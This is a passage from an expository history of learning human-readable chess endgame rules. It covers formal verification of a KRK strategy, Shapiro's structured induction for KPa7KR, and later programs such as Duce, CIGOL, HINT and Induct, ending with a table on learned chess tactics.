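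They first had to establish that the strategy makes only legal moves and that their simplified account of KRK agrees with the general rules of chess. They then proved six lemmas. One is that after any move by the strategy, Black cannot capture the rook. Another is that the strategy uses its last two steps, which just reposition the rook, only in the first three moves of the game.

The progress lemma uses both measures from the worked example. Squeezing can leave White's king further from the new critical square, as it did at move 3, so distance alone would be a poor measure. If $r$ is the room and $d$ the distance, a later position with values $r'$ and $d'$ counts as progress when

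$$r' < r \quad\text{or}\quad (r' = r \text{ and } d' < d).$$

Neither number can fall below zero, and the board limits how large $d$ can be, so this progress must end. A single king move that keeps the room the same may achieve neither improvement, so the lemma covers three moves at a time. It applies while the room is greater than 3.

The remaining lemmas deal with termination. Once the room is 3 or less, three more moves of squeezing, approaching or keeping the room always lead to a position where White can start the mate. A move that prepares mate leads to mate on the next turn, and the final move is checkmate. Only Isabelle could join the lemmas into one theorem, because neither the C program nor URSA could express the overall claim.

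The theorem also covers square boards of every size from 4 × 4 upwards. Tests showed that the original strategy had no move in some positions on the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 boards, so Janičić and colleagues relaxed one condition and added an eighth step for those sizes. The longest win takes 21 ply on a 4 × 4 board, 65 on the normal board and 153 on a 16 × 16 board.

Enumeration cannot cover infinitely many boards, so Janičić and colleagues had to describe each step in a way that does not grow with the board. For instance, they showed that the rook's largest possible squeeze always goes to one of 16 squares, which they could calculate from the pieces' positions. They also wrote every condition using only addition, subtraction and comparison, which is why they measured the room by its sides instead of its area. The software could then treat the board's width as an unknown and prove each lemma for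 all sizes at once. With full checking, this took about 37 minutes.

### What a person still has to check

A proof assistant cannot check whether a definition of checkmate matches what chess players mean by the word. Janičić and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of basic definitions that people inspect carefully. A person can also read the lemmas and follow how they combine. The software checks the cases within each lemma, which are too numerous for a person to check.

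Readable definitions can be slow to compute with. The readable definition of mate requires that the rook attacks Black's king and that the king has no legal move. A faster definition lists the few patterns in which mate can occur, but it is easy to get wrong. Janičić and colleagues wrote both and had URSA prove them equivalent, so people could read the clearer definition while the machine used the faster one.

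They also found that a loose instruction was easier to verify than an exact one. URSA took 8,285 seconds to prove the lemmas for a version that always makes the largest squeeze. It took 744 seconds for a version that allows any squeeze, and another 638 seconds to show that the exact version obeys the looser rules. The size of the squeeze affects how fast White wins, but any squeeze is enough for the proof.

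Splitting a lemma into smaller ones also made the proof faster. Even after other improvements, URSA needed 218 seconds to prove the lemma about the first three moves, which covers seven ply. It took 58 seconds to prove three simpler lemmas that together imply the original. When Janičić and colleagues spelled out exactly what holds before and after the moves, the time fell below 10 seconds. They think a person could now prove one part by hand, namely that the strategy sends the rook to safety only on its first move. But finding these conditions took far more human effort than stating the original lemma. Bratko's own version of one condition lacked a necessary clause about check, so a readable proof by hand can also have gaps.

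### When there is no simple measure of progress

KPK has a natural measure of progress, because a pawn never moves backwards. Niblett's strategy for it has seven rules, most of them for reaching one of a few patterns that favour White. In the main one, White's king is ahead of the pawn and the kings do not directly face each other. Niblett proved that White can then either promote the pawn or force the same pattern with the pawn further up the board.

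He kept these strategic rules separate from tactical hints about how to search for each pattern. A wrong hint could still lead to a wrong move, but it would affect only one rule, so it would be easier to find and correct.

Even in KPK, the subgoals are not always independent. White may be able to force one of two patterns but not choose which, because that depends on Black's reply. A program that tests the two goals one at a time would miss the win, so some of Niblett's rules combine two patterns in a single goal.

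King and rook against king and knight was much harder. The knight's side is trying to draw, so it has no sequence of goals to complete. Bratko's first table for that side relied almost entirely on holding goals, such as keeping the king and knight together, and usually checked that the side could maintain them for four ply. In tests in Edinburgh, it played at about the level of a chess master. Niblett considered the table easy to understand, though he admitted this was subjective.

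A database then revealed positions in which the king and knight were already apart and could draw only by moving further apart. Danny Kopec, a Senior Master, collected 20 such positions that the table got wrong. Bratko added a rule for one of these positions and a measure of how easily the knight could return to its king, and the revised table solved all 20.

Niblett used the database to look for positions likely to defeat the new version. He found more than a dozen after examining less than a tenth of the endgame. He also found two failures with the king and knight together, where extensive testing against a chess master had revealed no flaw. In one of these, the table's conditions held for the four ply that the program checked, but the trouble lay 12 ply ahead and the position was already lost.

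The revision also made the table harder to verify. The new measure could take more than 256 values, which made Niblett's automatic proof infeasible. He thought that adding a rule for every exception would make the table very large and unwieldy, and still wouldn't guarantee that it was correct. In his view, it would be considerably easier to supply the tactical knowledge for such an endgame through examples than to have an expert write it all out.

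## Learning a short rule for each subproblem from examples

Niblett's preference for examples matched the experience of people who built expert systems, programs that give specialist advice and explain it on demand. They usually interviewed a specialist and wrote down the rules. According to Shapiro, one working rule per person-day counted as adequate progress, and the largest collections built without learning had not grown far beyond 2,000 rules. He cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chess patterns.

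Michie came to believe that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. But experts regularly train apprentices, mostly by showing them well-chosen cases, and they have little trouble naming the features that matter. In structured induction, which Shapiro developed with Niblett, experts split the problem into parts and supply the features and cases, and a computer writes the rule for each part.

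### Splitting from the top, learning from the bottom

The expert first names the attributes most relevant to the problem. Any attribute that a programmer can't code directly becomes a subproblem with attributes of its own, and the splitting continues until the programmer can code every attribute at the lowest level.

Learning then starts with the lowest subproblems. A program induces a decision tree for each, and the expert tests the tree and asks for changes until satisfied. The tree gets a meaningful name and becomes an intermediate concept. The rule one level up uses its result like any other attribute. For example, a higher rule can test whether there is a double attack without repeating the conditions that define one. The last tree learned answers the original question.

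Splitting a problem into subproblems can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. In *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge*, Muggleton (1986) considers how to decide whether a row of binary digits contains an even number of ones. No single digit hints at the answer, so a single decision tree has to test every digit on every branch, which takes 65,536 examples for 16 digits. Muggleton splits the row in half and first finds whether each half has an even number of ones. The whole row has an even number exactly when the two halves match, both even or both odd. If the halving continues down to pairs, the task needs only 15 small rules with four examples each, or 60 examples in all, though few real problems split so neatly.

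Shapiro used two rules of thumb to keep the parts small. The code for an attribute should fit on one screen, and no subproblem's tree should use more than seven attributes. When one attribute grew to 55 lines, he divided its code into five named pieces and had the computer learn how to combine them, using the old code's answers as examples. The new version was 61 lines long, but no piece exceeded 21.

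### Contradictions and clashes

Quinlan's ID3 worked from a file of classified cases prepared in advance. Experts find it hard to supply a complete set like that, and do better when they can respond to a rule's mistakes. Shapiro therefore built Interactive ID3, which wraps the same algorithm in a program that an expert can use in conversation with the growing rule. The expert enters a chess position, a separate program works out its attributes, and the expert supplies the right answer. Interactive ID3 then does one of four things:

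- If the example contradicts the current rule, it adds the example to the training set, ready for the next round of learning.
- If the rule is right but this combination of attribute values is new, it holds the example in reserve and checks every later rule against it.
- If an earlier example had the same values and the same answer, it ignores the new one.
- If an earlier example had the same values and a different answer, it reports a clash.

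A contradiction means only that the program needs to learn a better rule. A clash is more serious, because no rule that uses the existing attributes can classify both examples correctly. In Shapiro's example, two animals are both long-legged, spotted, long-necked and herbivorous, but only one of them is a giraffe. Either someone has misclassified an animal, or the attributes leave out whatever distinguishes the two. The expert has to correct the example, redefine an attribute or add a new one.

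Shapiro got the best results by asking the expert for positions that the current rule would probably get wrong. This finds faults quickly, but a lack of clashes doesn't prove that the attributes are sufficient, because the expert may never have entered two positions that would clash.

### King and pawn against king

The first trial was KPK with Black to move, which has 83,622 legal positions. Niblett acted as the expert, and a database supplied all the answers. His earlier strategy suggested five subproblems. One was whether the pawn can reach the last rank without help from its king. Another dealt with pawns on the edge of the board, and the other three with pawns at different stages of their advance.

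These five were not quite enough. In a few positions, Black can stop either the pawn from running or White's king from reaching a winning pattern, but has no move that does both. The answer to each subproblem alone is "no", yet White wins. Niblett had met the same difficulty when he had to combine two patterns in a single goal. Shapiro dealt with it by adding one more attribute, "interfere", to the top-level tree.

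The finished rules were right on every position. Learning them took about 60 examples, compared with 304 for one of the smallest single trees that ID3 built from the same attributes without the subproblem structure. The rules took 19 milliseconds per position, compared with 24 for the average unstructured tree.

However, they were less readable than Shapiro wanted. For pawns on the edge of the board, he and Niblett needed eight rounds of revision to remove every clash, and the number of attributes rose from four to ten. They often resolved a clash by redefining an attribute to suit the one case that had failed, which then caused clashes elsewhere. The trees remained short, but the complexity moved into the code that defined the attributes, which became "cumbersome and internally opaque". Shapiro concluded that they should have designed extra attributes or subproblems instead.

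He also questioned whether every exception was worth including in the rule. Without the two attributes that handled special cases, the tree for a running pawn shrank from 17 nodes to 13 and was still right on 99.998 percent of positions. People could use the shorter rule almost everywhere and handle the remaining cases in some other way.

### King and pawn on a7 against king and rook

The main trial was KPa7KR with White to move, the endgame that chess masters thought nobody could reduce to rules. White wins in 129,825 of its 209,718 legal positions. The rules had to separate these wins from the draws and losses, and this time no database of answers was available.

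White's pawn needs only one move to promote, so Shapiro and his colleagues reasoned that White fails to win only when something delays the pawn and Black can exploit the delay. One such delay is a skewer, in which the rook attacks the king along a line and forces it to step aside, exposing a new queen behind it. In a fork, the rook attacks the king and queen from a square between them. The solution has nine trees on four levels and uses 36 attributes.

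| Tree | Question | Tests | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | Is the position won for White? | 5 | |
| Simple delay | Can Black exploit a delay to promotion? | 5 | Top level |
| Delayed skewer | Can Black force a skewer after a preliminary check? | 6 | Top level |
| Mate threat | Does a threat of checkmate delay the pawn? | 5 | Simple delay |
| King on a8 | Does White's own king block the pawn for long enough? | 4 | Simple delay |
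| King in check | Does White lose time by having to escape check? | 7 | Simple delay |
| Double attack | Can the rook attack the king and the new queen together? | 6 | Simple delay |
| Attack works | Can Black profit from a possible double attack? | 6 | Double attack |
| Black reaches a8 | Can Black soon attack the promotion square? | 5 | King in check |

The tree for a double attack reads like a checklist:

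1. If White's king is not on an edge, or is on a8, there is no double attack.
2. If Black's king is in the rook's way, there is none.
3. If the promoted pawn will attack Black's king, there is none.
4. If only Black's king guards the square where the rook will land, there is a double attack. If only White's king guards it, there is none.
5. If both kings guard the square or neither does, and the rook would land between White's two pieces, there is none.
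6. In the remaining cases, the answer comes from the subproblem "attack works".

Each step either settles the matter or leads to the next one. All nine trees have this form, which Shapiro calls linear.

### One position, step by step

White cannot win with a king on g8 and a pawn on a7 against Black's king on c7 and rook on d4. If White promotes to a queen, the rook moves to d8, where Black's king protects it, and gives check from between White's king and queen. If the queen takes the rook, Black's king recaptures and only the two kings are left. If White's king moves away, the rook takes the queen. If White moves the king before promoting, the rook goes to a4 and wins the pawn.

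The rules reach the same verdict, and a technique called self-commenting shows how. Michie suggested the idea. For each attribute and subproblem, someone writes a question and a text for each possible answer. The program prints the question when it begins the test and the answer when it finishes. For this position, it goes through 19 questions, shortened here:

- Is the position won for White?
  - Can White safely capture the rook? No.
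  - Does a black piece control a8? No.
  - Is White in stalemate? No.
  - Is there a good delayed skewer?
    - Are the kings in a special opposed pattern? No.
    - Is White's king one square from the relevant edge? No.
    - There is no delayed skewer.
  - Is there a simple delay to promotion?
    - Is there a mate threat? No, because there is no mating square.
    - Is White's king on a8? No.
    - Is White's king in check? No.
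    - Is there a double attack?
      - Is White's king on an edge, but not on a8? Yes.
      - Is Black's king in the rook's way? No.
      - Will the promoted pawn attack Black's king? No.
      - Which king guards the rook's landing square? Black's.
      - There is a double attack.
    - There is a simple delay.
  - The position is not won.

This printout comes from a version that tested for a delayed skewer before a simple delay. The final top-level tree tests for a simple delay right after testing whether White can capture the rook, so it needs fewer tests here.

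The nested form is awkward to read because the answer to an early question may come many lines later. Shapiro also drafted a version that gives the reasons before the conclusion, and a shorter one, suggested by Bratko, that leaves out tests that don't affect the result. For this position, the short version lists the four facts about the double attack, followed by the conclusion that promotion is delayed and White does not win. Danny Kopec, the chess master who had tested Bratko's tables, preferred the short version and liked the nested one least. That is one player's view of one example, and Shapiro had not yet written a program to produce the rearranged versions.

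Self-commenting faithfully reports which tests the program ran, because the same run produces both the verdict and the text. But a person writes the questions and could misdescribe the code behind them, which would produce a clear explanation of something the program did not do.

### From 1,918 errors to none

Shapiro built the first version with Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, two graduate students at the University of Illinois. None of the three was a strong player. Kopec then supplied batches of positions intended to break the rules and exposed 23 faults. A complete database became available only after this work, and Shapiro used it to check the version he had saved at each stage.

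| Stage | New examples | Examples so far | Positions wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 1,918 | 0.915% |
| 2 | 80 | 181 | 227 | 0.108% |
| 3 | 80 | 261 | 69 | 0.033% |
| 4 | 103 | 364 | 15 | 0.007% |

The first stage took four person-weeks and the other three together took six, so more than half of the work was spent on less than one percent of the positions. The last 15 errors took under two hours to correct. Self-commenting showed which attribute was giving the wrong result for each error, and Shapiro says that errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about 20 times as long. Some of the speedup may have come from the database, which supplied an exact list of the failures.

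The check also exposed a mistake in the database. With White's king on a3 and pawn on a7, and Black's king on a1 and rook on b8, the pawn can capture the rook and promote. The database wrongly counted this as a win. Promoting to a queen or rook leaves Black in stalemate, and a knight or bishop is too weak to force mate. The rules came from people and the database from exhaustive calculation, so they were unlikely to share mistakes, and each was a useful check on the other.

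Later work suggests the method did not guarantee such accuracy. Robert Reinke, another Illinois student, built rules for the same endgame with the pawn on b7, reusing most of the existing structure. His rules agreed with a database on 94.8 percent of positions. The structure fitted the new problem less well, and delayed skewers appeared in three parts of the solution.

In a report that Shapiro reprints, Reinke and his fellow student Daniel Fraisl also wrote that people had still done much of the induction. They could often tell what a tree should look like before they ran ID3, and they used the program more to find faults in their attributes than to discover rules. For them at least, learning from examples was mainly a way to make people define their ideas precisely and test them.

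### How much the structure contributed

Once the attributes were good enough to solve the whole endgame, Shapiro could give them to ID3 without splitting the endgame into subproblems. The 209,718 positions reduce to 3,196 distinct combinations of attribute values. ID3 needed 175 examples to build a single correct tree, 114 more than the 61 it needed to rebuild the nine structured trees.

He then trained 66 unstructured trees on the 61 examples alone. They were right on 72.1 percent of positions on average, which is poor, because always answering "won" would be right on 61.9 percent.

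Shapiro expressed this gap as a share, using the information measure by which ID3 chooses its tests. Before anyone applies a rule, the uncertainty about whether a position is won is 0.959 bits. The amount a rule removes is its information gain, calculated by treating the rule's answer as an attribute. A correct rule removes all 0.959 bits, and a faulty one removes only part. The 66 trees supplied 0.151 bits on average. Shapiro credited the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84 percent of the total, to the structure.

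Trees with 72 percent accuracy supply only 16 percent of the information. For example, a tree that correctly classified 72.1 percent of the won positions and 72.1 percent of the others would be right about 81 percent of the time when it predicted "won", but only about 61 percent of the time when it predicted "not won". It would supply only 0.14 bits of information and leave about 0.82 bits of uncertainty.

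The 84 percent figure may overstate the structure's contribution. Shapiro points out that ID3 has an easier task when it handles a few attributes at a time, so some of the gap may reflect a weakness in the algorithm. The result also varied widely among the 66 trees. The best supplied 0.410 bits, which would cut the structure's share to 57 percent.

The subtraction is a more basic problem, because it credits the structure with everything that is lost when the structure is removed. The same calculation would credit the examples with 100 percent, since removing them and keeping the structure would leave no rules at all. The figure measures how badly these 61 examples perform outside the structure for which they were chosen. It also leaves out what the experts contributed through the attributes, which both kinds of tree used. Gaines argues in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*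 that most of the expert knowledge lay in those attributes.

### Why the larger solution was easier to read

Shapiro generated 50 correct unstructured trees for KPa7KR. They had 95.6 nodes on average, and the smallest had 82. The structured solution was larger, so its readability cannot have come from its total size. Shapiro's thesis gives it 108 nodes, which matches the total for the nine trees printed there, while Gaines, citing Shapiro's later book, gives 122. Running the unstructured trees also took 15.5 percent less memory multiplied by processor time.

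The way it groups the tests is a more likely explanation. Each of the nine trees deals with one theme and has at most seven tests, so a player can keep its purpose in mind while reading it. The smallest unstructured tree mixes the themes. For example, the experts looked for directly opposed kings only when considering a delayed skewer, but in this tree the test appears on a branch about double attacks, after about ten others. To see why the test matters there, a player would have to remember all the earlier answers and work out what they have in common.

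Some of the extra length also helps a person understand each tree on its own. The tree for a king in check tests whether White can safely capture the rook, although the top-level tree has already dealt with every position where that is possible, so the repeated test never affects the result. The program included the test because it learned the subproblem in isolation, and someone reading only that tree would want to know about the capture.

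### How well the claim of readability holds up

Shapiro himself rated the unstructured rules learned from a database as poor for human use, the structured rules learned from a database as good, and the structured rules learned from an expert as excellent. Kopec and the students had also helped to make the rules and already knew what the names meant. Nobody tested whether players new to the rules could follow or apply them.

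Short, clear rules can still contain serious mistakes that a careful author overlooks, as the instruction manual at the end of the thesis shows. Shapiro translated the nine trees into plain English by hand and suggested using the result for teaching. The manual leaves out the top-level test for stalemate and gets the rule for "Black reaches a8" wrong. In the program, once Black's king is out of the rook's way, any one of four conditions is enough. The manual requires all four, two of which place Black's king on the a-file and on the eighth rank, so the king would have to be on a8 itself. The program is unaffected, but someone who followed the manual exactly could misjudge many of the 27,677 positions for which the program answers "yes" to this subproblem.

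A rule can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. With White's king on a8 and pawn on a7, and Black's king on c7 and rook on h8, White is already in checkmate. The program correctly answers "not won", but its explanation is that the king on a8 delays the pawn. That is how the program reached its answer, but the real reason is the checkmate. The experts had supplied an attribute for checkmate, and ID3 left it out because other attributes already gave the right answer in every such case.

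Checking answers against a database would never reveal this fault. Shapiro proposed letting the expert set conditions on the rule, such as requiring it to include the checkmate test, as well as supplying examples. Interactive ID3 could not enforce such conditions.

### Storms and transformers

Structured induction soon moved beyond chess. Muggleton, another of Michie's doctoral students, wrote a programming environment called Mugol that could induce a hierarchy of rules and explain its conclusions on demand. Its commercial version, RuleMaster, was the basis for two large industrial systems. WILLARD forecast severe thunderstorms, and EARL diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers from the gases dissolved in their oil. WILLARD reportedly consisted of 30 modules learned from about 140 examples, an average of fewer than five per module.

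No database gives the right answer for every storm or transformer, so the builders of these systems could not check every case as Shapiro had done. They depended more on experts to notice a bad rule by reading it. They also depended on people to find the subproblems, and Muggleton worked on the structure of both systems with their developers, Charlie Riese and Steve Zubrick.

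## Letting the machine find the subproblems

Muggleton later wrote programs that propose subproblems on their own. Researchers call this constructive induction when the program builds new attributes out of existing ones, and predicate invention when the new part is a relation between things, such as one piece standing next to another. In both cases, the program has to find parts that make its rules shorter, and a person has to recognise what those parts mean.

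### How an intermediate concept shortens a rule

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, illustrate the saving with Muggleton's task of recognising rows of binary digits that contain an even number of ones, here with five digits. Without intermediate concepts, the rules have to list every such row in full, which takes 16 rules with five conditions each. With three intermediate concepts, eight rules are enough. If "even" means "containing an even number of ones", they amount to this:

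- The last two digits are even if both are one or both are zero.
- The last three are even if the third digit is one and the last two are not even, or if the third is zero and the last two are even.
- The last four depend in the same way on the second digit and the last three.
- The whole row depends in the same way on the first digit and the last four.

Each line combines two rules with two conditions each, so the total falls from 80 conditions to 16. In the row 10110, the last two digits contain an odd number of 1s, the last three and the last four contain an even number, and the whole row contains an odd number.

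For $r$ digits, the flat version needs $2^{r-1}$ rules and the structured one needs $2(r-1)$. With 20 digits, that is 524,288 rules against 38. The structured version is shorter because it defines each concept once instead of spelling out the same combinations in every rule.

Fürnkranz and colleagues thought the shorter version was much easier to understand, but they knew of no psychological work that supported this. They also knew of no program that could learn such deep structures for realistic problems.

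### Duce

*Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* (Muggleton, 1987) describes a program that starts from examples and repeatedly rewrites them to make the whole set shorter. Each example is a rule whose conditions describe one case. Duce has six ways of rewriting rules, which Michie and Hayes-Michie illustrate with toy examples.

| Operation | What the rules have in common | What Duce does | Example |
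|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-construction | Different conclusions, some shared conditions | Turns the shared conditions into a new concept | Two tasks both require block B on A and block C on B, which becomes "stack" |
| Intra-construction | The same conclusion, some shared conditions | Turns the remaining conditions into alternative definitions of a new concept | A city has either a palace and cathedral or a castle, which become "sights" |
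| Dichotomisation | Opposite conclusions, some shared conditions | Turns the remaining conditions into a new concept and its opposite | A monarch and parliament make a "government"; a governor and police do not |
| Absorption | One rule contains all the conditions of another | Replaces those conditions with the other rule's conclusion | "Sails, mast and flag" becomes "sailing ship" |
| Identification | The same conclusion, but one rule has a single condition in place of several | Uses the several conditions to define the single one | "Colourless, odourless and non-reactive" defines "inert" |
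| Truncation | The same conclusion, some shared conditions | Drops all the other conditions | A fish is anything with gills and scales |

Duce prompts the user to name or reject each concept it creates. Other operations can extend the rules to cases that no example covered, so the user also has to judge whether the new rules are true. Truncation is the clearest case, since the shorter rule for a fish applies to animals of every size.

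Duce always looks for the operation that removes the most symbols. A simple count shows which concepts this favours. Suppose that $n$ rules share $s$ conditions. Replacing those conditions with one new term removes $s-1$ symbols from each rule, but the definition of the new term adds $s+1$. The net saving is

$$n(s-1)-(s+1).$$

A concept that combines two conditions therefore leaves the number of symbols unchanged when three rules use it and saves one symbol when four do. Duce favours combinations that are long or common in the examples. These may not be the ones that matter to an expert, so it is important that the method lets the user reject a concept.

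Michie and Hayes-Michie ran prototype versions of Duce and its successor, CIGOL, that accepted every proposal automatically, and incorrect generalisations usually got into the rules.

### Naming a relation after two examples

CIGOL can invent relations as well as attributes. Michie and Hayes-Michie show part of a session in which it began to learn which KRK positions are illegal. Its only information about each position was the square each piece stood on.

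The user entered a position with White's king on c4, the rook on h1 and Black's king on d5, which is illegal because the kings are next to each other. In the second example, both kings were one rank higher, on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the kings on the c- and d-files and the rook on h1 is illegal. The user rejected this, since the kings could be far apart on those files. CIGOL then proposed a new relation between the kings' ranks, which held for 4 and 5 and for 5 and 6. It provisionally named the relation "p39" and prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

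According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, this kind of approval ensures that the finished program is both correct and comprehensible. But the name "adjacent" was broader than the rule it described. CIGOL's definition covered only two pairs of ranks, so the program could not yet recognise ranks 1 and 2 as adjacent. In both pairs the second number was one higher than the first, so the examples fitted "successor" just as well, a name that Michie and Hayes-Michie say the same relation might receive in another field. More examples could complete the definition, but a reader who saw only the word "adjacent" would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

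### Duce and Shapiro's endgame

Muggleton regarded the restructuring of KPa7KR as Duce's main achievement. Bratko, acting as the chess expert, found the program's new concepts meaningful. Gaines reports that Duce produced a correct solution quickly compared with Shapiro's original work.

The solution had 13 subproblems and 553 rules, an average of more than 42 rules per subproblem. The largest tree Shapiro allowed, with seven yes-or-no tests in a line, has only eight branches and so amounts to eight rules. An expert could find the name of one of Duce's concepts sensible and still be unable to check its definition mentally. Muggleton did not publish the solution in detail, so the evidence that people could read it is one expert's opinion of the concepts.

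### Splitting a table of examples

Bratko later helped develop HINT, a program that finds intermediate concepts without asking anyone about them. *Machine Learning by Function Decomposition* (Zupan, Bohanec and colleagues, 1997) adapted a method engineers had used since the 1950s to design digital circuits. The method divides one large table into two smaller ones, where the result of the first is an input to the second.

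Their introductory example has three attributes, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a result $y$. $x_3$ is either low or high, while the other attributes and the result can also be medium. That makes 18 possible combinations of attribute values, and the program has examples of 11.

HINT first divides the attributes into two groups, such as $x_1$ in one and $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the other. It then arranges the examples in a grid, with a row for each value of $x_1$ and a column for each combination of values of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The entries are the values of $y$, and a dash means there is no example.

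| $x_1$ | $x_2$ low, $x_3$ low | $x_2$ low, $x_3$ high | $x_2$ medium, $x_3$ low | $x_2$ medium, $x_3$ high | $x_2$ high, $x_3$ low | $x_2$ high, $x_3$ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | low | low | medium | low | high |
| Medium | – | – | medium | – | medium | high |
| High | high | – | – | – | high | – |
| **New concept** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two columns are compatible if they never have different entries in the same row. A dash counts as matching any entry. Four of the columns are compatible with one another, so HINT gives them all the label 1. The other two conflict with these and with each other, so each gets its own label. The labels are the values of a new concept, $c$, which replaces $x_2$ and $x_3$.

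The program now has one small table that gives $c$ for each combination of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and another that gives $y$ for each combination of $x_1$ and $c$. It can split these again if they are still large enough. In larger problems, finding the smallest number of groups can take too long, so HINT uses a fast method that may produce more groups than necessary.

HINT can decide whether a split is worthwhile by comparing the number of bits needed to write out the tables before and after it. A table with $N$ cells and $k$ possible entries per cell takes $N\log_2 k$ bits. The original table takes $18\log_2 3$, or 28.5 bits. The new tables have six and nine cells, with three possible entries per cell, and take 23.8 bits together. Only the split shown here shortens the description. Pairing $x_1$ with $x_3$ would produce a concept with four values and take 31.0 bits, and pairing $x_1$ with $x_2$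 would produce one with five values and take 36.7 bits.

A person can now look for meaning in the labels. If 1, 2 and 3 stand for low, medium and high, then $c$ is the lower of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and $y$ is the higher of $x_1$ and $c$. Zupan and colleagues found the concepts from the other two splits harder to interpret.

Merging the columns also fills some of the gaps. When $x_1$ is high, $x_2$ is low and $x_3$ is high, HINT predicts that $y$ is high, because other columns with the label 1 have "high" in that row. It can fill four of the seven gaps this way, but not the other three, because no example has the same label in the same row. Someone who reads the rule as "lower" and "higher" can fill those too, so the human interpretation again goes beyond what the program has learned. This time the interpretation is probably right, but the 11 examples do not prove it.

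### What HINT found

Zupan and colleagues tested HINT on six datasets. It was generally more accurate than C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, on five of them and about as accurate on the sixth, a set of 24 cases about contact lenses.

Zupan and colleagues attached more importance to the concepts HINT found. Two of the data sets came from hierarchical models that people had built to evaluate cars and to rank nursery school applications. HINT recovered both hierarchies from the examples, except that it split some of the original concepts further. This is impressive, but the examples were generated by a hierarchy, had no errors and covered every possible case. Zupan and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of problems may have favoured the method.

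The other results were harder to read. One artificial problem included the rounded average of three numbers, which HINT split into two steps with an intermediate concept that people would not normally name. In another, the answer was "yes" if exactly two of six attributes had their first value. HINT found functions that count such values, which is a different but reasonable way to describe the rule. Zupan and colleagues did not try to interpret the contact-lens structure without an expert.

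*Function Decomposition* concludes that HINT should not run completely automatically. It recommends using the method to propose concepts for experts to review and interpret. HINT can find a split without help, but a person must still decide whether the parts mean anything.

### Does the structure matter at all?

Gaines questioned whether a readable solution needed Shapiro's subproblems. His program, Induct, learns rules with exceptions. It starts with a default answer, adds the conditions under which that answer is wrong, and can then add exceptions to those exceptions. Different paths through the resulting graph can share conditions, which avoids much of the repetition in a decision tree.

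Gaines first tried this on one of Quinlan's simpler problems with a rook and knight, which had 647 cases. C4.5 produced 15 rules, which Induct could reduce to a default that the game is safe, with one compound exception. The exception requires the rook to attack both the king and the knight along a line, with certain distances between the pieces. The default covers 613 cases and the exception 34.

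For KPa7KR, Gaines gave Induct all 3,196 combinations of attribute values from Shapiro's work. He ran it once with the nine subproblems and once without them. The two resulting graphs were similarly compact, and their main branches were largely the same. Most of the differences concerned 53 unusual cases. The graph made without subproblems also treated a delayed skewer as relevant only when White's king was not in check. Shapiro's rules lacked this sensible condition, which Gaines thinks the experts probably intended.

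This does not show that a better way of writing rules can replace the work of splitting the problem, because Shapiro's experts devised the attributes while they were splitting it. In Gaines's diagram of their solution, 33 of the 36 attributes appear in only one of the nine trees. The attributes for a delayed skewer, for instance, describe little else. Induct was not given the subproblems by name, but the attributes it was given were already mostly grouped by subproblem.

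Gaines largely accepts this point. He writes that the attributes may structure the problem, and that one could tell which subproblem an expert was working on from the attributes the expert was considering. He also notes that deriving these attributes from the squares the pieces occupy is a large step, which Induct did not take.

His result still shows that exceptions are useful. Without the subproblems, ID3 had mixed unrelated themes, whereas Induct kept related conditions together. A stronger test of whether the subproblems were needed would use attributes from experts who had never divided up the endgame, or no expert attributes.

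Induct left the attribute for stalemate out of the more compact graph. The structured graph uses it for 47 cases, but other rules give the right answer in 45 of them, and a rule about White's king on a8 covers the other two. The answers are all correct, but a player who wanted to know why White had failed to win would not learn from the graph that the position was stalemate. Shapiro had found the same problem with checkmate. A program that looks for the shortest correct rules can drop a concept that players would use in an explanation if the rules are correct without it.

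Gaines judged the graph comprehensible himself and did not test it on players. When Induct learns the graph's groups of conditions directly, they have no names. Someone who already knows Shapiro's solution can recognise the delayed skewer, but a newcomer would have to work out what its conditions have in common.

### Goals from an expert and a database

An expert can also help by explaining individual examples while the program is learning. Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko (2009) applied this approach to the endgame of king, bishop and knight against king (KBNK) in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*. Chess books commonly list this endgame among the basic checkmates, but many players find it difficult.

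Their program learned rules that pair a kind of position with a goal, and a short search found moves to reach the goal. When the rules failed to account for an example from the database, the expert explained what mattered in that position, and the program had to use that explanation when it learned new rules. The researchers turned the resulting goals into textbook instructions for players. The goals were readable largely because an expert had supplied the ideas behind them.

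But the experts' own divisions are not always a reliable standard. Michie and Hayes-Michie asked experts to divide a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops into phases, and printed the three replies without names. One player saw no special phases. Another described three, lasting 10, 33 and 28 moves. The third placed the boundaries after moves 5, 24 and 60, then wondered whether the phases that people "invent" are "really there".

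That player also observed that people need an organised procedure, not necessarily the shortest win. It is reasonable to judge a set of subgoals by the same standard. Players need to be able to recognise the goals and win by pursuing them. The goals don't have to be phases that were already hidden in the database, and more than one set may work.

### Learning tactics from chess games

Most of this work concerned endgames, where researchers can check every answer against a database. No such database exists for a full game of chess, so *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) compared learned rules with chess engines' evaluations. The rules came from PAL, a system Eduardo Morales built in 1992. PAL uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit positive examples of a concept and exclude negative ones. People supply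 background knowledge, such as the definition of a threat by one piece against another.

Krishnan and Martens took seven patterns that PAL had learned, including the fork, skewer and pin, and adapted them to suggest moves. They tested these tactics on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games. They measured how much worse an engine rated each suggested move than its own best move, and called this gap divergence (lower is better). They used two engines, the very strong Stockfish 14 and a version of Maia that imitates human players at beginner level.

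| Tactic | Positions where it applies | Divergence from Stockfish 14 | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
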